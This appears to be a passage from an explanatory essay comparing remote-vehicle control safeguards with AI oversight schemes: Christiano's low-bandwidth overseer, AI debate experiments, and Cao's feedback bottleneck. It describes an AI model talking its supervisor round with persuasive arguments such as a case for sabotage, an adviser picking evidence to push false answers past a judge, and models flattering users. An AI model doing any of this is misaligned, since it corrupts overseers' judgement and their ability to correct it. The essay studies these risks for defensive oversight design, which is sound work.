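The other companies' letters to Markey describe ways to limit what an intruder can do. At Waymo, each assistant's account can open only the tools that the assistant has passed a test for. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, which should stop an attacker from recording a "proceed" command and replaying it later at a busy junction.

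An attacker can also block the link. Nuro's vehicles bring themselves to a safe state if they lose their connection completely, so jamming could halt them but not steer them. A halted fleet can obstruct ambulances, but it is much less dangerous than a hijacked one.

### Tesla's limits, and the cost of each choice

Tesla's letter describes safeguards on remote driving besides the speed limits of 2 miles per hour for taking over and 10 for driving. Operators need a hardware security device to log in, and they can connect only to vehicles that internal software assigns to them. The system limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before accepting a command.

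A speed limit reduces the harm from a hijacking as well as from a mistake. A car at 10 miles per hour has one-ninth the kinetic energy it has at 30. The limit works against an attacker only if the car itself enforces it, because an attacker could bypass a limit in the operator's software. According to the letter, the car's automated driving system has to grant direct access, which suggests that at least some of the checks run on board.

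Authorised remote operators have also crashed Tesla's cars. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, both with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In July 2025, an operator drove a car over a kerb into a metal fence, and in January 2026, another hit a construction barricade. ArenaEV gives the speeds as 8 and 9 miles per hour, both within Tesla's limit. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports a third crash, in May 2026, when an operator helping a car out of a dead-end road drove it into a tree stump. These crashes confirm that a low speed limit makes crashes milder but doesn't prevent them. They don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often its operators drive remotely.

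Aurora's choice is riskiest when a truck has stopped somewhere dangerous and its software cannot find a safe way to move. Suppose a truck stops on a railway crossing after a sensor fails. An assistant who knows that a train is coming can suggest a path but cannot make the truck take it, and a mechanic may arrive too late. Tesla uses this kind of case to defend its remote driving, saying that an operator can quickly move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee.

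Tesla's limits also have drawbacks. An operator cannot take over a car at normal driving speed, so remote driving cannot prevent a crash that the software fails to predict. The connection check may also rule out remote driving when the mobile network is overloaded, which is likely in a citywide emergency.

Waymo's tool for moving a vehicle slowly onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles is a compromise. It lets an operator clear a lane but do little else, which also limits what a hijacker could do with it.

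The comparison depends partly on how many vehicles one failure can affect. A truck that nobody can move is usually a problem in one place, while a flaw in a remote-driving system could expose a whole fleet at once. Aurora's choice therefore seems better for heavy trucks on fast roads. The case for Tesla's is stronger for cars on city streets, provided the cars enforce the speed limit themselves.

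### A supervisor who can be talked round

Messages from an AI model can also make its supervisor's judgment worse. A long, well-written argument gives the model more opportunity to do this than a short answer does. This can happen even if the model intends no harm, because training on people's approval may have rewarded persuasive text.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers an extreme version of the problem in *Universality and security amplification*. He defines an attack as a series of messages, such as a clever argument for sabotage, that makes someone stop cooperating with the people they are supposed to help. Adding reviewers doesn't help if the same argument persuades all of them.

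Christiano's proposal is part of *iterated amplification*, a method for training AI on human judgement. A person, called the overseer, answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing them to AI assistants. Developers then train a new model to imitate the answers that the overseer and assistants produce together, and this model becomes the assistant in the next round. One successful attack could spread through the group, because a corrupted assistant can pass the harmful message to the others.

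A *low-bandwidth overseer* sees only questions and assistants' answers that come from a small set of inputs, which people can check for attacks in advance. The overseer can forward other material to assistants without looking at it, so the group can work on a long document that no single member reads.

### What fits into 27 bits

To decide which inputs are simple enough, Christiano imagines asking a thoughtful person to pick a question at random, by any sensible method. If the person picks question Q with probability µ(Q), its complexity in bits is

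k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

Complexity here is the measure Shannon used for how much information a message carries, which is greater for rarer messages. A short string of random letters can therefore have higher complexity than a long but common question.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions picked this way would not include an attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Picking one question from 10⁸ takes log₂ 10⁸, or about 27 bits, and picking one from 10³⁰ takes about 100. Both limits are guesses, and Christiano did not know where between them attacks would begin to appear. The table below shows how much fits within each limit.

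| Content | 10⁸ possible inputs (27 bits) | 10³⁰ possible inputs (100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with 16 grey levels | 6 | 24 |
| Random lower-case letters | 5 | 21 |
| Random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary English at 1 bit per character | About 5 words | About 20 words |

A five-word message leaves little room for manipulation, while 20 words are enough for a threat or a bribe. At 10 bits per second, a person could take in the five words in less than three seconds.

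The limit has to cover everything the overseer remembers, because a series of 27-bit messages could convey an argument of any length. Each small task therefore needs an overseer with no memory of the other tasks. Unlike a real person, an AI model that imitates the overseer can start afresh every time.

Christiano's case for 10⁸ depends on how many questions people can check. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would write about 2 million a year and take 50 years to reach 100 million. But Christiano expects that even a modest effort to look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a year of the same ten people's work could equal 20 million to 2 billion random checks. No such effort would be enough for 10³⁰, since all 8 billion people on Earth, writing at the same pace, would need about 600 trillion years to write that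 many questions.

Splitting a question makes its parts simpler in Christiano's sense only if each part hides enough of the original. For example, someone asked when an event happened cannot tell whether the full question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano assumes that the random method picks a part of some other question half of the time. If each question has 16 parts, a part is therefore simpler when it hides more than log₂(2 × 16) = 5 bits of the original. This threshold is only an illustration, since Christiano expects someone to find a better definition of complexity.

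### Objections to the narrow overseer

A lookup table could replace an overseer who can receive only 10⁸ different inputs. Someone would record the overseer's answer to each input once, and software would then look up the answers. If each answer took 100 bytes, the table would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. So any reason to doubt that a group of lookup tables could do a task is also a reason to doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

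Christiano accepts this and sees it as an advantage. If the overseers are capable enough, a table of their answers would be a compact "core" for reasoning, which could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour when used enough times. A computer processor similarly builds complicated calculations out of a few simple operations. But a processor also needs a program, and here the answers in the table would have to include all the instructions for splitting up hard questions, which nobody has yet written.

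Splitting a task into small pieces also loses *tacit knowledge*, the things people can do without being able to explain how. Christiano discusses an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the approach. A translator who reads a whole French sentence draws on years of experience, but may have no rules to pass on. If each overseer sees only a few words, the translation gets worse, and eventually the group may only be able to look up words in a dictionary.

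Christiano would accept losing some skills, as long as the group can still learn to use outside sources such as human translators. But information from outside can contain an attack, so the group would have to weigh each source's benefit against its risk.

The most serious objection is that answers that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful plan. Suppose one overseer answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What would be best according to those values?" Neither question looks dangerous, but together they produce a machine that pursues its own, possibly wrong, description of the user's values instead of continuing to follow the user's instructions. Christiano regards this as an open problem and thinks overseers would have to understand it in advance. The small inputs that protect each overseer from manipulation also make it harder to notice what their combined answers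 will lead to.

### A debate over one pixel

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game that suggests even recognising a picture can be done in pieces of a few bits. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel.

Suppose the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each reply commits the liar to a more specific claim, until a single pixel can show who is right. Most claims are never tested this way, because a debater who could disprove a claim with a pixel but doesn't is in effect admitting that the claim is true.

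A short debate can settle a very large question. For example, one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

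The game partly answers the objections, because it suggests that people can break down a judgement about a whole picture into claims that can be checked separately. However, Irving and colleagues had played the cat-and-dog version only informally. It is also unclear how a debater could win by explaining the difference between two similar faces, since people can often recognise such a difference but not describe it.

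The judge in this game receives limited evidence but unlimited talk, which is how a manipulative argument would reach the judge. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a true argument if they already believe the opposite. The game would match Christiano's proposal only if each small claim went to a different overseer.

### Experiments with narrow evidence

Irving and colleagues also tested a version without conversation, in which a program judged images of handwritten digits. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without this rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

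This experiment compared debate only with random pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares debate with a single adviser, using a judge that sees 4 of an image's 36 squares. In one test, the judge had learned only from random squares. As a single adviser got better at choosing squares that would convince this judge, the adviser's own answers became less accurate, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six sets of images. Debate largely prevented this decline.

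The same judge could identify 99% of handwritten digits from the four most helpful squares, but a lone adviser trying to convince it chose squares that supported false answers. Limiting the amount of evidence therefore gives little protection if the machine being checked chooses which evidence gets through.

When the researchers trained the judge on squares that an adviser or debaters had chosen, debate lost its advantage. On handwritten digits, the lone adviser's answers were right 94.4% of the time, and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. Judges that can follow arguments may benefit more. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that debate did better than one-sided advice in their tests only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

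### How much feedback can teach

Supervisors' feedback is also a limited channel, separate from the limits on what they see. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback in two stages. People first turn what they want into a judgement, then express it as a rating, a label or a comment. The stage with the smaller capacity sets the limit, so a more detailed rating form doesn't help people who cannot make finer judgements.

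Suppose a person might want any of M equally likely things, and the machine has to work out which from the feedback. If every wrong choice is equally bad, Cao's result becomes

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

where C is the average number of bits that the feedback can carry about the target. With 1,024 possible targets, log₂ M is 10. Four bits of feedback then leave an error rate of at least 50%, and an error rate of 10% requires at least 8 bits. With about a million possible targets, it requires 17. The feedback needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of targets, which Cao uses as a measure of how complex people's values are.

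The formula gives a minimum error rate, and the true rate can be much higher. For 1,024 targets and one bit of feedback, the minimum is 80%. But one yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of targets, so a guess would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot lower this minimum by itself. The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Each target is drawn independently of the others, and the machine gets one feedback signal about each.
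- What the machine already knows about the situation doesn't reveal which target is the right one.
- The targets are distinct enough that an action suited to one causes at least a fixed loss under any other.
- Every action can be matched to one target, so that a wrong match always causes that loss.

The first assumption matters most. If people answer many questions about the same target, the information adds up. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one of a million possibilities, as in the game Twenty Questions. C then has to count all 20 answers, and the minimum error falls to zero. Cao's limit is therefore most relevant to wishes that vary between people or situations, each of which gets little feedback, and less relevant to broad principles that thousands of ratings reflect.

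The second assumption is also doubtful for language models. They are trained on a great deal of text about what people want before they receive any feedback, so the possible targets are not equally likely at the start.

Cao suggests that once training has extracted all the useful information from feedback, further training fits the model to the quirks of the people who gave the feedback. This could help explain why models flatter their users, since people tend to rate agreement highly. The explanation is plausible, but the formula doesn't establish it. Cao also leaves measuring C to future work, so it is not yet known how close current systems are to the limit.

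Where feedback does limit what a model can learn, developers can ask for written reasons or corrections instead of a single rating. Widening this channel is less risky than widening one that steers a vehicle, because a steering command has to take effect at once, while developers can check feedback for errors or tampering before they train on it.
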